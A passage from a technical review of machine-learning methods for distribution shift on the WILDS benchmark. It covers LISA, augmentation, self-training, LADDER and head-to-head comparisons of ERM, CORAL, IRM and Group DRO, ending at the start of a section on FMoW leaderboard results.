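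The theory behind LISA assumes that the two classes differ in the same way in every domain. Suppose the classes differ by 1 in a useful feature, and a background feature averages +1 in one domain and −1 in the other. If 80% of one class comes from the first domain and 80% of the other from the second, the pooled classes differ by 1 in the useful feature and by 1.2 in the background. Within each domain, the background difference is zero. LISA's pairs bring the learned rule closer to the within-domain difference. For features with bell-shaped distributions and a strong link between domain and label, Yao and colleagues prove that LISA has a lower worst-group error than ERM or ordinary mixup, up to sampling error. The proof would not cover a feature like coat colour in iWildCam, which helps only in daylight photos.

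LISA scored above ERM on all five WILDS datasets tested. On CivilComments, its worst-group accuracy was 72.6%, against 70.0% for Group DRO. On the other four, its gains over ERM ranged from 0.9 points on Amazon to 6.8 points on Camelyon17, where LISA reached 77.1%.

The reason for LISA's gains is less certain than its scores. On Camelyon17, FMoW and RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells under 1,139 genetic treatments, the best version of LISA blended any two examples of the same class, regardless of domain. This may be because domain and label are only weakly associated in these datasets, as Yao and colleagues found. On Camelyon17, blending only examples from the same class and the same hospital already gave 75.5%, although such pairs cannot weaken a link between hospital and label. Most of the gain there may therefore come from ordinary augmentation, and scores varied by more than six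 points between seeds, the random starting points of training runs. In a separate test on data without spurious correlations, which are links between a feature and the label that hold in training but not at test time, ordinary mixup beat LISA.

### Altered copies and a model's own labels

Data augmentation helps with a shift if it alters inputs in ways that resemble how test domains differ and keeps the labels correct. Tissue slides nearly meet both conditions, because hospitals stain slides differently, random colour changes imitate some of that variation, and recolouring a tumour doesn't change its label. In the 2021 extension of WILDS by Sagawa and colleagues, a set of alterations that included colour changes raised ERM's accuracy on Camelyon17 from 70.8% to 82.0%. The same approach made no difference on PovertyMap, where a model estimates household wealth from seven-channel satellite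 images, because the usual alterations were designed for ordinary colour photos.

Self-training uses unlabelled examples, often from the test domain itself. The simplest version, Pseudo-Label, trains the model on its own current predictions as labels in every batch. FixMatch takes the model's prediction on a lightly altered copy of an example and trains the model to make the same prediction on a heavily altered copy. Noisy Student fully trains a teacher model on labelled data, uses it to label the rest, and then trains a student model on both sets.

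Self-training assumes that the first model is mostly right in the new domain and that its mistakes do not follow a pattern. Suppose it labels 90 of 100 new slides correctly. If the ten mistakes are scattered, the correct labels for similar slides can outweigh them. If all ten are healthy slides with a dark stain that were labelled as tumour, the student model trained on these labels learns that a dark stain means tumour. Keeping only the first model's confident labels will not remove these mistakes if it is confident about them too.

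When pseudo-labels are generated may also matter. On Camelyon17, Noisy Student improved on ERM, while Pseudo-Label and FixMatch fell below it. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that updating the pseudo-labels continually from the start of training may hurt, whereas Noisy Student generates them only after the teacher is fully trained.

GlobalWheat breaks several of these assumptions. The task is to draw a box around every wheat head in photos of fields, and the test fields are in countries absent from training. Cropping a photo can remove a wheat head, and flipping it moves every head, so the original boxes are no longer correct. Software can move the boxes along with the image, but methods that require the same prediction for both copies of a photo would need redesigning. Colour changes leave the boxes in place, but they imitate only some of the differences between farms. LISA is also hard to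 apply, because it is unclear which other photos have "the same label" as one with 40 boxes. Pseudo-Label trains on the first model's predictions, which are often wrong in the new countries. ERM's accuracy there was 50.5%, and Pseudo-Label reduced it to 42.7%.

Molecules are harder still for augmentation and self-training. In OGB-MolPCBA, a model predicts the results of 128 laboratory tests from a molecule's structure, and the test molecules have different core structures, called scaffolds, from the training molecules. Small edits can change what a molecule does. For example, removing a carbon atom and its two hydrogens from ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, gives methanol, which is poisonous. No standard edit imitates a new scaffold while preserving all 128 results, and the average of two molecular structures is usually not a molecule. ERM's average precision was 28.3%, so, averaged over cut-offs,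 fewer than a third of the molecules it flags as active really are. ERM may still be right about most molecules, since few are active in any one test, but a student model trained on its predictions would learn about the active ones mainly from ERM's errors. Pseudo-Label lowered average precision to 19.7%.

Pseudo-Label has another problem when the model predicts a number. If a model estimates a village's wealth at 0.4 and then trains on 0.4 as the correct answer, its error is zero and it learns nothing. In classification, turning a 90% probability into a definite "yes" still leaves an error for training to reduce.

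### Weighting whole domains at test time

A developer can weight classifiers when applying a model to a new domain, instead of weighting examples during training. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, argue that the right prediction rule may vary between domains, so one invariant rule can be too restrictive. Their method, LADDER, trains one network to extract features that predict the label and another to extract style, such as lighting and background. It then freezes both networks and fits a separate classifier for each training domain.

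For a new domain, LADDER takes a set of unlabelled images and measures the distance $d_e$ between their styles and those of each training domain $e$. It keeps the $K$ nearest domains and averages their classifiers' scores with the weights

$$w_e = \frac{e^{-d_e/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j/\tau}} ,$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly distance counts. With two neighbours at distances 1 and 2 and $\tau = 1$, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. This works only if domains that look alike have similar prediction rules and some training domain lies close to the new one.

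On FMoW, with years as the training domains, LADDER averaged 50.2% test accuracy over five seeds, compared with 46.7% for ERM. It reached 49.7% when all years had equal weight, so most of the gain does not depend on the assumption about style. Accuracy in the worst region, which is the official WILDS score, was 31.5% for LADDER and 30.7% for ERM, and this gap is smaller than the variation between ERM's seeds.

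The weights mattered much more on iWildCam, where the experiment used 64 training cameras. Accuracy was 42.3% for ERM, 44.4% for LADDER with equal weights and 61.7% for LADDER with style weights. But WILDS scores iWildCam by macro F1. F1 combines the share of a species' photos that the model identifies with the share of its identifications of that species that are right. Macro F1 averages this over all species, so rare ones count as much as common ones. On that measure LADDER scored 11.6 against 11.2 for ERM. ARM-CML, another method that adapts to each camera's unlabelled photos, scored 14.7. LADDER probably improved accuracy more than macro F1 because cameras in similar places photograph the same common animals, so style helps it guess which species are common at a new camera but does little for rare ones. ERM had neither the unlabelled test photos nor the information about which camera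 took each one, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of LADDER's design.

### Which datasets fit which assumptions

A method can fail to beat ERM even on a dataset that satisfies the method's main assumption. In RxRx1, each domain is one laboratory experiment, and every training experiment contains each treatment once. Camelyon17 has equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, the small images cut from its slides. Label shift should therefore not hurt CORAL on either. Yet in the comparison by Yao and colleagues, CORAL scored 28.4% against 29.9% for ERM on RxRx1, and 59.5% against 70.3% on Camelyon17. The entries below are inferences from how the datasets were collected and split, not predictions of which method will score highest.

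| Method | What must be true | Plausible on | Doubtful on |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, DANN | Labels are about equally common in all domains, and matching features brings the same classes together | Camelyon17, RxRx1 | iWildCam |
| IRM | Some features predict the label equally well everywhere, and training domains outnumber the features that shift | RxRx1, if few features shift | Camelyon17 (three training hospitals), iWildCam (label shift) |
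| Fish | Useful features push the network the same way in all domains, and misleading ones do not | Camelyon17, if stain misleads differently at each hospital | Any dataset with a shortcut common to all training domains |
| Matching within classes | The same classes appear in many domains | Camelyon17, RxRx1 | iWildCam |
| Experts for subsets of domains | Domains form clusters that share useful features | iWildCam, FMoW | Camelyon17 (too few domains to cluster) |
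| Group DRO | Test groups appear in training with labels, and high loss means neglect | CivilComments, regions in FMoW | Camelyon17, iWildCam, Amazon |
| Group balancing | Test groups appear in training, and a misleading feature dominates the data | CivilComments | Camelyon17, iWildCam, Amazon |
| LISA | Classes differ in the same way in every domain, and blended examples make sense | CivilComments, Camelyon17 | GlobalWheat, OGB-MolPCBA |
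| Augmentation | The alteration imitates the shift and keeps the label true | Camelyon17, partly FMoW and iWildCam | OGB-MolPCBA, PovertyMap, crops in GlobalWheat |
| Self-training | Unlabelled data exist, and the first model is mostly right there without patterned mistakes | Camelyon17, perhaps FMoW | GlobalWheat, OGB-MolPCBA, RxRx1 (no unlabelled data in WILDS) |
| LADDER | Unlabelled test images exist, and domains that look alike have similar prediction rules | iWildCam for common species | iWildCam for rare species |

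## Head-to-head comparisons by the benchmark's authors

The researchers who built WILDS published two large comparisons in 2021, which make it possible to check whether methods do well where their assumptions hold. If they do, CORAL should do well on RxRx1 and Camelyon17, where every training domain has about the same mix of labels, and Group DRO should do well on CivilComments. The first comparison used only labelled data, and the second added unlabelled data. Both used models of that time, such as ResNet-50 for photos and DistilBERT for text. These are small by today's standards, so the rankings may not carry over to current models.

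### Four methods on labelled data

Koh and colleagues used one network architecture for each dataset and trained it with ERM, CORAL, IRM and Group DRO. They used an out-of-distribution (OOD) validation set to choose hyperparameters and decide when to stop training. For iWildCam, this set holds photos from 32 cameras that appear in neither the training nor the test data. Most scores are averages over three random seeds, but CivilComments has five and Camelyon17 has ten because its results vary so much between runs. For PovertyMap, they ran each method once on each of five different splits of the countries into training, validation and test sets.

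The tuning favoured ERM because Koh and colleagues generally chose the learning rate and similar settings for ERM and reused them for the other methods. A learning rate that suits ERM may not suit training with an added penalty. They also tried three penalty weights for CORAL, from 0.1 to 10, and four for IRM, from 1 to 1,000. They kept the default step size for Group DRO.

The table gives each method's average test score, the standard deviation across runs and, in brackets, the method's rank. Higher scores are better. In Py150, a model completes Python code from repositories that are not in the training data.

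| Dataset | Score | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Macro F1 | 31.0 ± 1.3 (2) | 32.8 ± 0.1 (1) | 15.1 ± 4.9 (4) | 23.9 ± 2.1 (3) |
| Camelyon17 | Accuracy | 70.3 ± 6.4 (1) | 59.5 ± 7.7 (4) | 64.2 ± 8.1 (3) | 68.4 ± 7.3 (2) |
| RxRx1 | Accuracy | 29.9 ± 0.4 (1) | 28.4 ± 0.3 (2) | 8.2 ± 1.1 (4) | 23.0 ± 0.3 (3) |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Average precision | 27.2 ± 0.3 (1) | 17.9 ± 0.5 (3) | 15.6 ± 0.3 (4) | 22.4 ± 0.6 (2) |
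| CivilComments | Worst-group accuracy | 56.0 ± 3.6 (4) | 65.6 ± 1.3 (3) | 66.3 ± 2.1 (2) | 70.0 ± 2.0 (1) |
| FMoW | Worst-region accuracy | 32.3 ± 1.3 (1) | 31.7 ± 1.2 (2) | 30.0 ± 1.4 (4) | 30.8 ± 0.8 (3) |
| PovertyMap | Correlation, worse of urban and rural | 0.45 ± 0.06 (1) | 0.44 ± 0.06 (2) | 0.43 ± 0.07 (3) | 0.39 ± 0.06 (4) |
| Amazon | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | 53.8 ± 0.8 (1) | 52.9 ± 0.8 (3) | 52.4 ± 0.8 (4) | 53.3 ± 0.0 (2) |
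| Py150 | Accuracy on method and class names | 67.9 ± 0.1 (1) | 65.9 ± 0.1 (2.5) | 64.3 ± 0.2 (4) | 65.9 ± 0.1 (2.5) |
| GlobalWheat | Detection accuracy | 51.2 ± 1.8 | – | – | 47.9 ± 2.0 |
| **Mean rank, nine datasets** | | **1.4** | **2.5** | **3.6** | **2.5** |

ERM comes first on seven of the nine datasets where all four methods ran, second on iWildCam and last on CivilComments. GlobalWheat is an object detection dataset, and CORAL and IRM do not transfer easily to that task, so it has only two scores and does not count towards the ranks.

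The mean rank favors ERM, but it gives ERM's lead of 0.01 on PovertyMap the same weight as its deficit of 14 points on CivilComments. CivilComments is also the only one of the nine datasets with a pure subpopulation shift, so the most relevant result for such shifts makes up one ninth of the average. A developer whose test groups all appear in training would learn more from the CivilComments result than from the mean rank.

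Group DRO scored below ERM on every dataset except CivilComments, although on Camelyon17 and Amazon the gap was small compared with the variation between runs. This is consistent with Group DRO's guarantee, which covers new mixtures of the training groups but not new domains.

Some of the ranks depend on which unseen domains serve as the test set. The OOD validation sets also come from unseen domains, so they provide a second ranking. On RxRx1 and OGB-MolPCBA, where the gaps are large, both rankings have the same order. On Camelyon17, ERM is first at the test hospital but last at the validation hospital, with 84.9% against 86.2% for both CORAL and IRM. On PovertyMap, IRM is third on the test set and first on the validation set. CORAL's only first place on a test set is on iWildCam, but on the validation cameras it scored 37.0 against ERM's 37.4.

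### Why ERM came last on CivilComments

The CivilComments score is the lowest accuracy across 16 groups, one for each combination of eight identities that a comment may mention and two labels, toxic and non-toxic. ERM classified 92.2% of all test comments correctly, but only 57.4% of the toxic comments that mention religions other than Christianity and Islam. It was generally less accurate on toxic comments, which are a minority of the dataset, than on non-toxic ones.

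Koh and colleagues therefore also trained a model on toxic and non-toxic comments sampled equally often, regardless of the identities they mentioned. They then divided the comments into four groups, by label and by whether they mentioned Black identity, and used these groups to train CORAL, IRM and Group DRO. The scores in the main table come from the four-group runs.

| Method | Groups drawn equally often | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
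|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 92.2 | 56.0 ± 3.6 |
| Reweighting | Two (label) | 89.8 | 69.2 ± 0.9 |
| Group DRO | Two (label) | 90.2 | 69.1 ± 1.8 |
| Reweighting | Four (label and Black identity) | 89.2 | 66.2 ± 1.2 |
| CORAL | Four | 88.7 | 65.6 ± 1.3 |
| IRM | Four | 88.8 | 66.3 ± 2.1 |
| Group DRO | Four | 89.9 | 70.0 ± 2.0 |

Balancing the two labels accounts for 13.2 of the 14 points that separate Group DRO from ERM. The remaining 0.8 points are well within the variation between seeds.

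The gains from CORAL and IRM come from sampling. The implementation draws examples from every group equally often before applying either penalty, and this sampling alone scored 66.2%. Adding the CORAL penalty lowered the score by 0.6 points, and adding the IRM penalty raised it by 0.1. Koh and colleagues draw the same conclusion and add that their search chose the lowest penalty weights. However, they report a weight of 10 for CORAL, the highest value they list for that search. If that figure is right, even a strong penalty made little difference.

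The information about identities helped little. Koh and colleagues chose Black identity because, after Group DRO had balanced the labels, accuracy on non-toxic comments that mention it was 72.2%, the lowest for any identity. Training on the four groups slightly improved accuracy on comments that mention Black identity but lowered it on others, such as non-toxic comments that mention LGBTQ people. A version of Group DRO with 512 groups, one for every combination of label and identities, scored about the same.

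If label-balanced training replaced ERM in the CivilComments row, it would rank second, and ERM's mean rank would improve from 1.4 to 1.2. But balancing labels lowered the score on iWildCam from 31.0 to 26.2 and on Amazon from 53.8% to 52.0%. Balancing directly helps the CivilComments score, which counts accuracy on toxic and non-toxic comments separately. The iWildCam score also counts every class equally, yet balancing hurt there, perhaps because the network trained repeatedly on the same few photos of rare species.

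In the second comparison, Sagawa and colleagues also balanced the labels when they trained ERM on CivilComments, but their model's worst-group accuracy was 66.6%, compared with 69.2% in the first. Both teams trained DistilBERT for up to five passes over the data, but Sagawa and colleagues raised the batch size from 16 to 48 and replaced a grid of four learning rates with ten random draws. Group DRO's 70.0% beats their baseline by 3.4 points and the earlier one by 0.8, so its measured advantage depends on which of the two nearly identical baselines one uses.

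### Poor fit and poor transfer

A low test score can mean that a model learned the task badly, or that it learned the task well but from features that do not carry over to new domains. Scores on new examples from the training domains help distinguish the two.

IRM's worst results are mostly failures to learn the task. On RxRx1, it reached 9.9% on new images from the training experiments, against 35.9% for ERM. On iWildCam's training cameras, it scored 22.4 against ERM's 47.0. On OGB-MolPCBA, its average precision was 15.9% on the training molecules themselves, against 36.1% for ERM. CORAL had the same problem on OGB-MolPCBA, at 20.0%.

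Small domains are one likely reason. Each training batch for CORAL and IRM contains a few domains, with eight examples from each by default. A batch of 16 photos on iWildCam therefore covers two cameras, and CORAL compares two 2,048-by-2,048 covariance matrices, each estimated from eight photos. In OGB-MolPCBA, the average training scaffold has only 7.8 molecules.

Koh and colleagues suspect a further problem with IRM on iWildCam. The usual way to estimate its penalty is to split a domain's examples in half and multiply the slopes of the loss on the two halves. If a camera took only two photos, with slopes of +1 and −1, the average slope is zero and the penalty should be too, but the product is −1. Training can then lower the total loss by pushing the two slopes further apart, without making the model more invariant. The bias shrinks as domains grow, and the median camera took 194 photos,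 so it may explain only part of IRM's low score.

Every experiment in RxRx1 applies the same treatments, which made the dataset look suitable for CORAL and IRM. But each experiment uses only one of four types of human cell, and the types look different. A network that makes two experiments look alike may have to discard information about the cell type that could help it recognize a treatment. Koh and colleagues mention this mix of cell types as a difficulty for methods that treat all domains in the same way.

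On Camelyon17, CORAL transferred poorly to the test hospital. It reached 95.4% on new patches from the training hospitals, slightly above ERM's 93.2%, but 59.5% at the test hospital, where ERM scored 70.3%. The hyperparameter search selected the lowest CORAL penalty weight it included, 0.1. It also selected the lowest weights for both CORAL and IRM on FMoW, PovertyMap and OGB-MolPCBA, so performance on the validation domains might have been even better with no penalty. A weight of zero would not quite reproduce ERM, because the implementation of these methods also samples every domain equally often. Outside CivilComments, no run separates the effect of this sampling from the effect of the penalty.

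On FMoW, Koh and colleagues trained the methods with years as domains, but WILDS scores accuracy in the worst region, which was Africa for all four methods. Group DRO was therefore used to even out losses between years rather than regions.

Using regions as groups might not have helped either. On images from before 2013, ERM's accuracy was 69.1% in Africa, higher than in Asia (58.9%) or Europe (58.4%). On images from 2016 onwards, it dropped to 32.3% in Africa but stayed above 55% everywhere else. Group DRO gives more weight to groups with high training losses, and there was no sign in the earlier images that Africa would need it. Koh and colleagues suggest that part of the drop comes from label shift, since the African images show far fewer recreational facilities and many more single homes.

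Nine datasets that differ in so many ways are too few to identify causes from the ranks alone. CivilComments, for instance, differs from RxRx1 in the type of shift, the balance of labels, the number of groups, the network and the score. Runs that change one thing at a time are more informative. The ranking suggested that robustness methods help with subpopulation shift, but a single extra run showed that most of the gain came from balancing two labels.

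### Adding unlabelled data

The second comparison came with WILDS 2.0, an extension of the benchmark. Sagawa and colleagues added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten datasets. They left out Py150, because code always contains the next token the model must predict, and RxRx1, because researchers rarely have unlabelled data for that task. They ran more than 600 experiments.

This time, most methods had their own learning-rate search, which removed one of the advantages ERM had in the first comparison. Each method was tried with ten random combinations of settings per dataset, and the methods that use unlabelled data got about twice as much compute as ERM. ERM still outperformed the other methods in most cases, so unequal tuning is unlikely to be the main reason for its lead.

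Besides CORAL, DANN and the self-training methods, Sagawa and colleagues tested pretraining on the unlabelled data followed by ordinary training on the labelled data. For images they used SwAV, which trains a network to assign differently altered copies of an image to the same cluster. For text they used masked language modelling, which trains a network to fill in hidden words. They did not tune the settings of the pretraining itself.

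In the table, ERM includes data augmentation on the first four datasets and balanced labels on CivilComments. The scores are the same as in the first table. The last row is a check on a different benchmark, DomainNet, where a model learns to recognize objects in photos and is tested on sketches.

| Dataset | Source of unlabelled data | ERM | CORAL | DANN | Pseudo-Label | FixMatch | Noisy Student | Pretraining |
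|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Other cameras | 32.2 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 30.3 | 31.0 | 32.1 | 29.0 |
| Camelyon17 | Test hospital | 82.0 | 77.9 | 68.4 | 67.7 | 71.0 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| FMoW | Test years | 34.8 | 34.1 | 34.6 | 33.7 | 32.1 | 37.8 | 36.3 |
| PovertyMap | Test countries | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.33 | – | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| GlobalWheat | Test fields | 50.5 | – | – | 42.7 | – | 49.3 | – |
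| OGB-MolPCBA | Test scaffolds | 28.3 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 19.7 | – | 27.5 | – |
| CivilComments | Other comments | 66.6 | – | – | 66.9 | – | – | 65.7 |
| Amazon | Test reviewers | 54.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 52.3 | – | – | 53.9 |
| DomainNet | Test sketches | 35.9 | 33.6 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 50.2 | 39.7 | 38.2 |

On WILDS, only five of the 35 results are better than ERM's, and one of these, Pseudo-Label on CivilComments, is ahead by 0.3 points. The other four are Noisy Student and SwAV on Camelyon17 and FMoW. On Camelyon17, both methods also varied less across seeds, with a standard deviation of about 2 points compared with 7.4 for ERM. SwAV's gain of 1.5 points on FMoW is less certain because it is no larger than the standard deviation of ERM's scores.

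The choice of baseline matters a great deal on Camelyon17. Augmentation alone improved ERM by 11 points there, more than either Noisy Student or SwAV added on top. Sagawa and colleagues also used augmentation for all the other methods on this dataset, so the fair baseline is ERM with augmentation. CORAL scored 4 points below that baseline, but it would have seemed to gain 7 points if they had compared it with ERM without augmentation. Augmentation helped much less on iWildCam (1.6 points) and FMoW (1.1 points).

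Results this poor could come from faulty code, so Sagawa and colleagues ran the check on DomainNet. Every method except CORAL beat ERM there, FixMatch by more than 14 points, which indicates that most of the implementations work. The check doesn't show this for CORAL, and Sagawa and colleagues found no published CORAL result for the same shift to compare with. Tuning was also easier on DomainNet, where they followed common practice and chose settings using labelled sketches from the test domain. On WILDS they had to choose settings using domains other than the test domain, so better-informed tuning may explain some of the success on DomainNet.

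### Explanations for the mixed results

Sagawa and colleagues explain the results partly by the type of data. Noisy Student and SwAV rely heavily on augmentation, which works better for ordinary photos than for molecules, text or the bounding boxes in GlobalWheat. This fits the successes on Camelyon17 and FMoW, but it does not explain why DANN, Pseudo-Label and FixMatch fell so far behind on Camelyon17. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that Pseudo-Label and FixMatch did badly there because they continually update their pseudo-labels. Such updating can't be harmful in itself, because FixMatch also does it on DomainNet, where it was by far the best method.

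The labelled and unlabelled patches in Camelyon17 also differ in how often they contain tumour, which may matter more for DANN and CORAL. Koh and colleagues balanced the labelled patches so that half contain tumour. Sagawa and colleagues drew the unlabelled patches at random from whole slides, where about 95% of patches are normal. Camelyon17 therefore meets the assumption of equal label frequencies only in the original benchmark. By the label-shift argument, if DANN matched the features of the two sets perfectly, its error rates on them would add up to at least 45 percentage points. This could explain much of DANN's fall from 82.0% to 68.4%.

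The other datasets give this explanation mixed support. On FMoW, where Koh and colleagues found no comparably large label shift between the earlier and later years, DANN and CORAL were within a point of ERM. However, DANN trailed ERM by only 0.3 points on iWildCam, where label frequencies vary greatly between cameras, but by 7.9 points on OGB-MolPCBA, where they are similar in the training and test sets. Label shift is therefore at most one of several causes.

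The source of the unlabelled data is another possible explanation. For iWildCam, the unlabelled photos came from 3,215 additional cameras, none of them test cameras, and no method beat ERM. Sagawa and colleagues point out that FixMatch was originally tested on labelled and unlabelled images from the same distribution. In addition, about 13% of the extra photos show species that are missing from the labelled data, so any pseudo-label for them is wrong. But every method trailed ERM on PovertyMap, GlobalWheat, OGB-MolPCBA and Amazon, even though all four had unlabelled data from the test domains.

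The failure on PovertyMap is the hardest to explain. The dataset's numerical labels are a problem for self-training, but SwAV does not use them during pretraining and still scored lower than ERM (0.45 against 0.49). However, the scores vary by 0.05 or more depending on how the countries are divided.

For the text datasets, Sagawa and colleagues suggest that DistilBERT's training text already resembled online comments and product reviews, which would leave little to gain from more pretraining. They also note that both datasets test models on particular groups or users. Earlier successes with extra pretraining came from moving a model to a new subject area, such as biomedical papers.

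For four datasets, Sagawa and colleagues had the true labels of the "unlabelled" examples and could train ERM on them. This gives a rough ceiling for self-training, because it shows what perfect pseudo-labels would achieve:

| Dataset | ERM | Best method with unlabelled data | ERM with the hidden labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 32.2 | 32.1 | 44.0 |
| FMoW | 34.8 | 37.8 | 58.7 |
| CivilComments | 66.6 | 66.9 | 69.4 |
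| Amazon | 54.2 | 53.9 | 56.4 |

On FMoW and iWildCam, the extra images would help a lot if they were correctly labeled, so the methods are limited by the quality of their pseudo-labels or by how they use the images. On the text datasets, even correct labels for the extra data add less than three points, so no self-training method could have gained much. On Amazon, labels for 268,761 reviews by the test users raised the score to 56.4%, compared with 54.7% for labels on 2.9 million reviews by other users.

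### CORAL in both comparisons

CORAL is the only method besides ERM that appears in both comparisons, and six datasets have CORAL scores from both. In the first comparison, CORAL matched features between training domains, such as two cameras. In the second, it treated all the labelled data as one domain and all the unlabelled data as another. The table shows CORAL's score minus ERM's.

| Dataset | Matching training domains | Matching labelled and unlabelled data |
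|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | +1.8 | −4.3 |
| Camelyon17 | −10.8 | −4.1 |
| FMoW | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| PovertyMap | −0.01 | −0.13 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | −9.3 | −1.7 |
| Amazon | −0.9 | −0.9 |

CORAL now clearly lost on the one dataset where it had won, and its deficit on PovertyMap grew from negligible to large. The batch sizes, the tuning and, for images, the augmentation also changed, so the choice of domains may not be the only reason for the different results. For the molecules, it is probably a large part of the reason. In the first version, CORAL had to compare scaffolds with about eight molecules each and could not fit the training data. In the second, it compared two large pools in batches of up to 4,096 molecules, and most of its deficit disappeared.

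## What the public leaderboard shows

Koh, Sagawa and their colleagues compared training methods while keeping the network mostly fixed. Developers who submit to the public leaderboard can also change the network and the pretraining data, and these changes account for many of the highest scores.

*WILDS v1.0 Release* (Sagawa, 2020) announced the benchmark with seven datasets on 14 December 2020. By July 2021 there were ten, and according to a post on the Stanford AI Lab blog, the gradient-matching method Fish led on several of them. That December, *WILDS v2.0 Release* (Koh, 2021) added a separate track for methods that use unlabelled data. The labelled data and metrics stayed the same, so scores from before and after the update are comparable.

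### Rules for submissions

Koh and colleagues ask developers to tune their methods on the official out-of-distribution validation sets and use the test sets only for the final evaluation. They also ask for scores on the training domains, so readers can tell a model that is better everywhere from one that loses less under the shift. The primary leaderboard is for training algorithms that keep the default network and add no outside data. Entries with a different network or extra pretraining go on a separate leaderboard.

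Developers submit each run's predictions as a file, and standard code computes the scores. Koh and colleagues encourage developers to test on every dataset their method applies to, but the evaluation script on the WILDS website skips any dataset without predictions, so developers can enter a method for just one dataset.

MillionTrees' *Submissions* page gives a more detailed set of rules, for a later benchmark on trees in aerial images whose format follows that of WILDS. Every submission needs at least three seeds and must not use the test set for training or model selection. A standard submission must meet four more conditions:

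- It uses the official validation data, either in-distribution (without the shift) or OOD.
- It uses them only to choose settings, and does not add them to the training set afterwards.
- It uses no other data, labelled or unlabelled.
- The model does not adjust itself to the statistics of each test batch.

Non-standard submissions only have to follow the rules on seeds and the test set. MillionTrees also accepts "unofficial" entries, which are reimplementations by people who did not develop the method. It treats them as equally valuable because better tuning may improve on the original result. Three seeds would be few for Camelyon17, where Koh and colleagues used ten.

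### iWildCam: larger networks, similar losses at new cameras

The leading scores on iWildCam come mostly from large pretrained networks. In *Finetune like you pretrain*, Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022) compared the macro F1 score of their method, FLYP, with those of the top four leaderboard entries in December 2022. FLYP fine-tunes CLIP, OpenAI's model pretrained on images and their captions, using the same loss as in pretraining. Model soups, the previous leader, averages the weights of more than 70 fine-tuned models. Another entry, ABSGD, is a reweighting method.

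| Method | Network | Training cameras | New cameras | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLYP | Large vision transformer, higher resolution | 59.9 | 46.0 | 13.9 |
| Model soups | Large vision transformer | 57.6 | 43.3 | 14.3 |
| ERM | Large vision transformer | 55.8 | 41.4 | 14.4 |
| ERM | PNASNet, a convolutional network | 52.8 | 38.5 | 14.3 |
| ABSGD | ResNet-50 | 47.5 | 33.0 | 14.5 |

Of the five, only ABSGD uses the default ResNet-50. Its score of 33.0 is close to the 32.8 that CORAL reached in the benchmark team's first comparison and the 32.2 that ERM with augmentation reached in the second. Ordinary training reached 41.4 with a larger network.

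The last column is almost constant. The leading models recognize animals better at all cameras, but their scores still drop about 14 points at new ones. The drop did shrink as a share of the score on the training cameras, from 31% for ABSGD to 23% for FLYP. A developer who needs good predictions at a new camera would still choose FLYP, but its lead is not evidence that its loss function makes the model less sensitive to the shift.

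Goyal and colleagues also tested FLYP on a smaller version of CLIP, using the same network for all methods. On new cameras, ordinary fine-tuning scored 35.0 and FLYP scored 35.6, a difference smaller than FLYP's reported uncertainty of 1.2 points. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with CLIP's original weights raised FLYP to 37.1 and left ordinary fine-tuning at 35.0. Switching to the large network then added almost nine points. CLIP without any fine-tuning scored only 11.0, so the pretrained model is of little use here until it is trained on labelled wildlife photos.

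Even the order of the top two depends on the metric. *Contextual Vision Transformers for Robust Representation Learning* (Bao and Karaletsos, 2023) lists plain accuracy for the same dataset, with 79.3% for model soups and 76.2% for FLYP. FLYP may therefore do better on rare species and worse on common ones. The paper's own model, ContextViT, reached 82.9% accuracy, but this does not show that it beats FLYP's 46.0 on the official metric.

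An overview table on Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists a slightly higher macro F1 of 46.4 but doesn't name the method. It describes the dataset as having 186 species, whereas the current WILDS version has 182, so the score may come from a different version of the data.

### Camelyon17: stain colour and pretraining

Developers have passed 92% on Camelyon17 by training on slides with altered colours or by using a generative model to imitate differences between domains. For the first approach, Wizwand's *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)* lists 92.1% for ERM with augmentations designed for this dataset and 94.6% for ContriMix, which also varies stain appearance. MBDG, which takes the second approach, has 93.3%. LISA has 77.1%, and ERM without the dataset-specific augmentations has 70.8%.

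An aggregator can copy results wrongly, and this table mislabels a vision transformer as a DenseNet-121, which is a convolutional network. But two of its figures match better sources. Yao and colleagues report the same score for LISA, and Kumar, Shen and colleagues (2022) give 93.3% for MBDG in *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD*. They took the MBDG figure from the official leaderboard on 28 September 2022, as the best result from a method that did not use OOD data for tuning.

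The second way is to start from a better pretrained network. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned seven such networks with four variants of ordinary training. All 28 combinations scored between 83.0% and 96.7% at the test hospital, so the worst beat LISA by almost six points. None used a penalty for differences between hospitals or weighted one hospital more than another.

The optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights, also had a large effect. A large CLIP model reached 83.2% when Kumar and colleagues trained all its layers with a standard optimizer, and 96.5% when they froze the first layer, which holds less than 1% of the weights in such networks. This difference was not visible in scores at the training hospitals, where all 28 combinations scored between 99.3% and 99.7%. Two leaderboard entries with the same pretrained network and loss can therefore differ by 13 points because of a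 training detail that few readers would notice.

Bao and Karaletsos have the highest score, 97.5%. They pretrained a network on unlabelled slides from the three training hospitals, then fitted a linear classifier to its features. Without their new component, the network scored 93.8%, while a linear classifier on a CLIP model 14 times as large scored 92.6%. Pretraining on suitable slides therefore helped more than using a larger model in this comparison.

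The remaining 3.7 points come from an extra input that summarizes images from the same hospital, which lets the network adjust to them. At test time, these are unlabeled images from the test hospital, which would probably make ContextViT a non-standard submission under rules like those of MillionTrees. But it still scored 97.0% when it could use only the image it was classifying, so access to other test images explains little of the result.

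### FMoW: a tie at 49.9%

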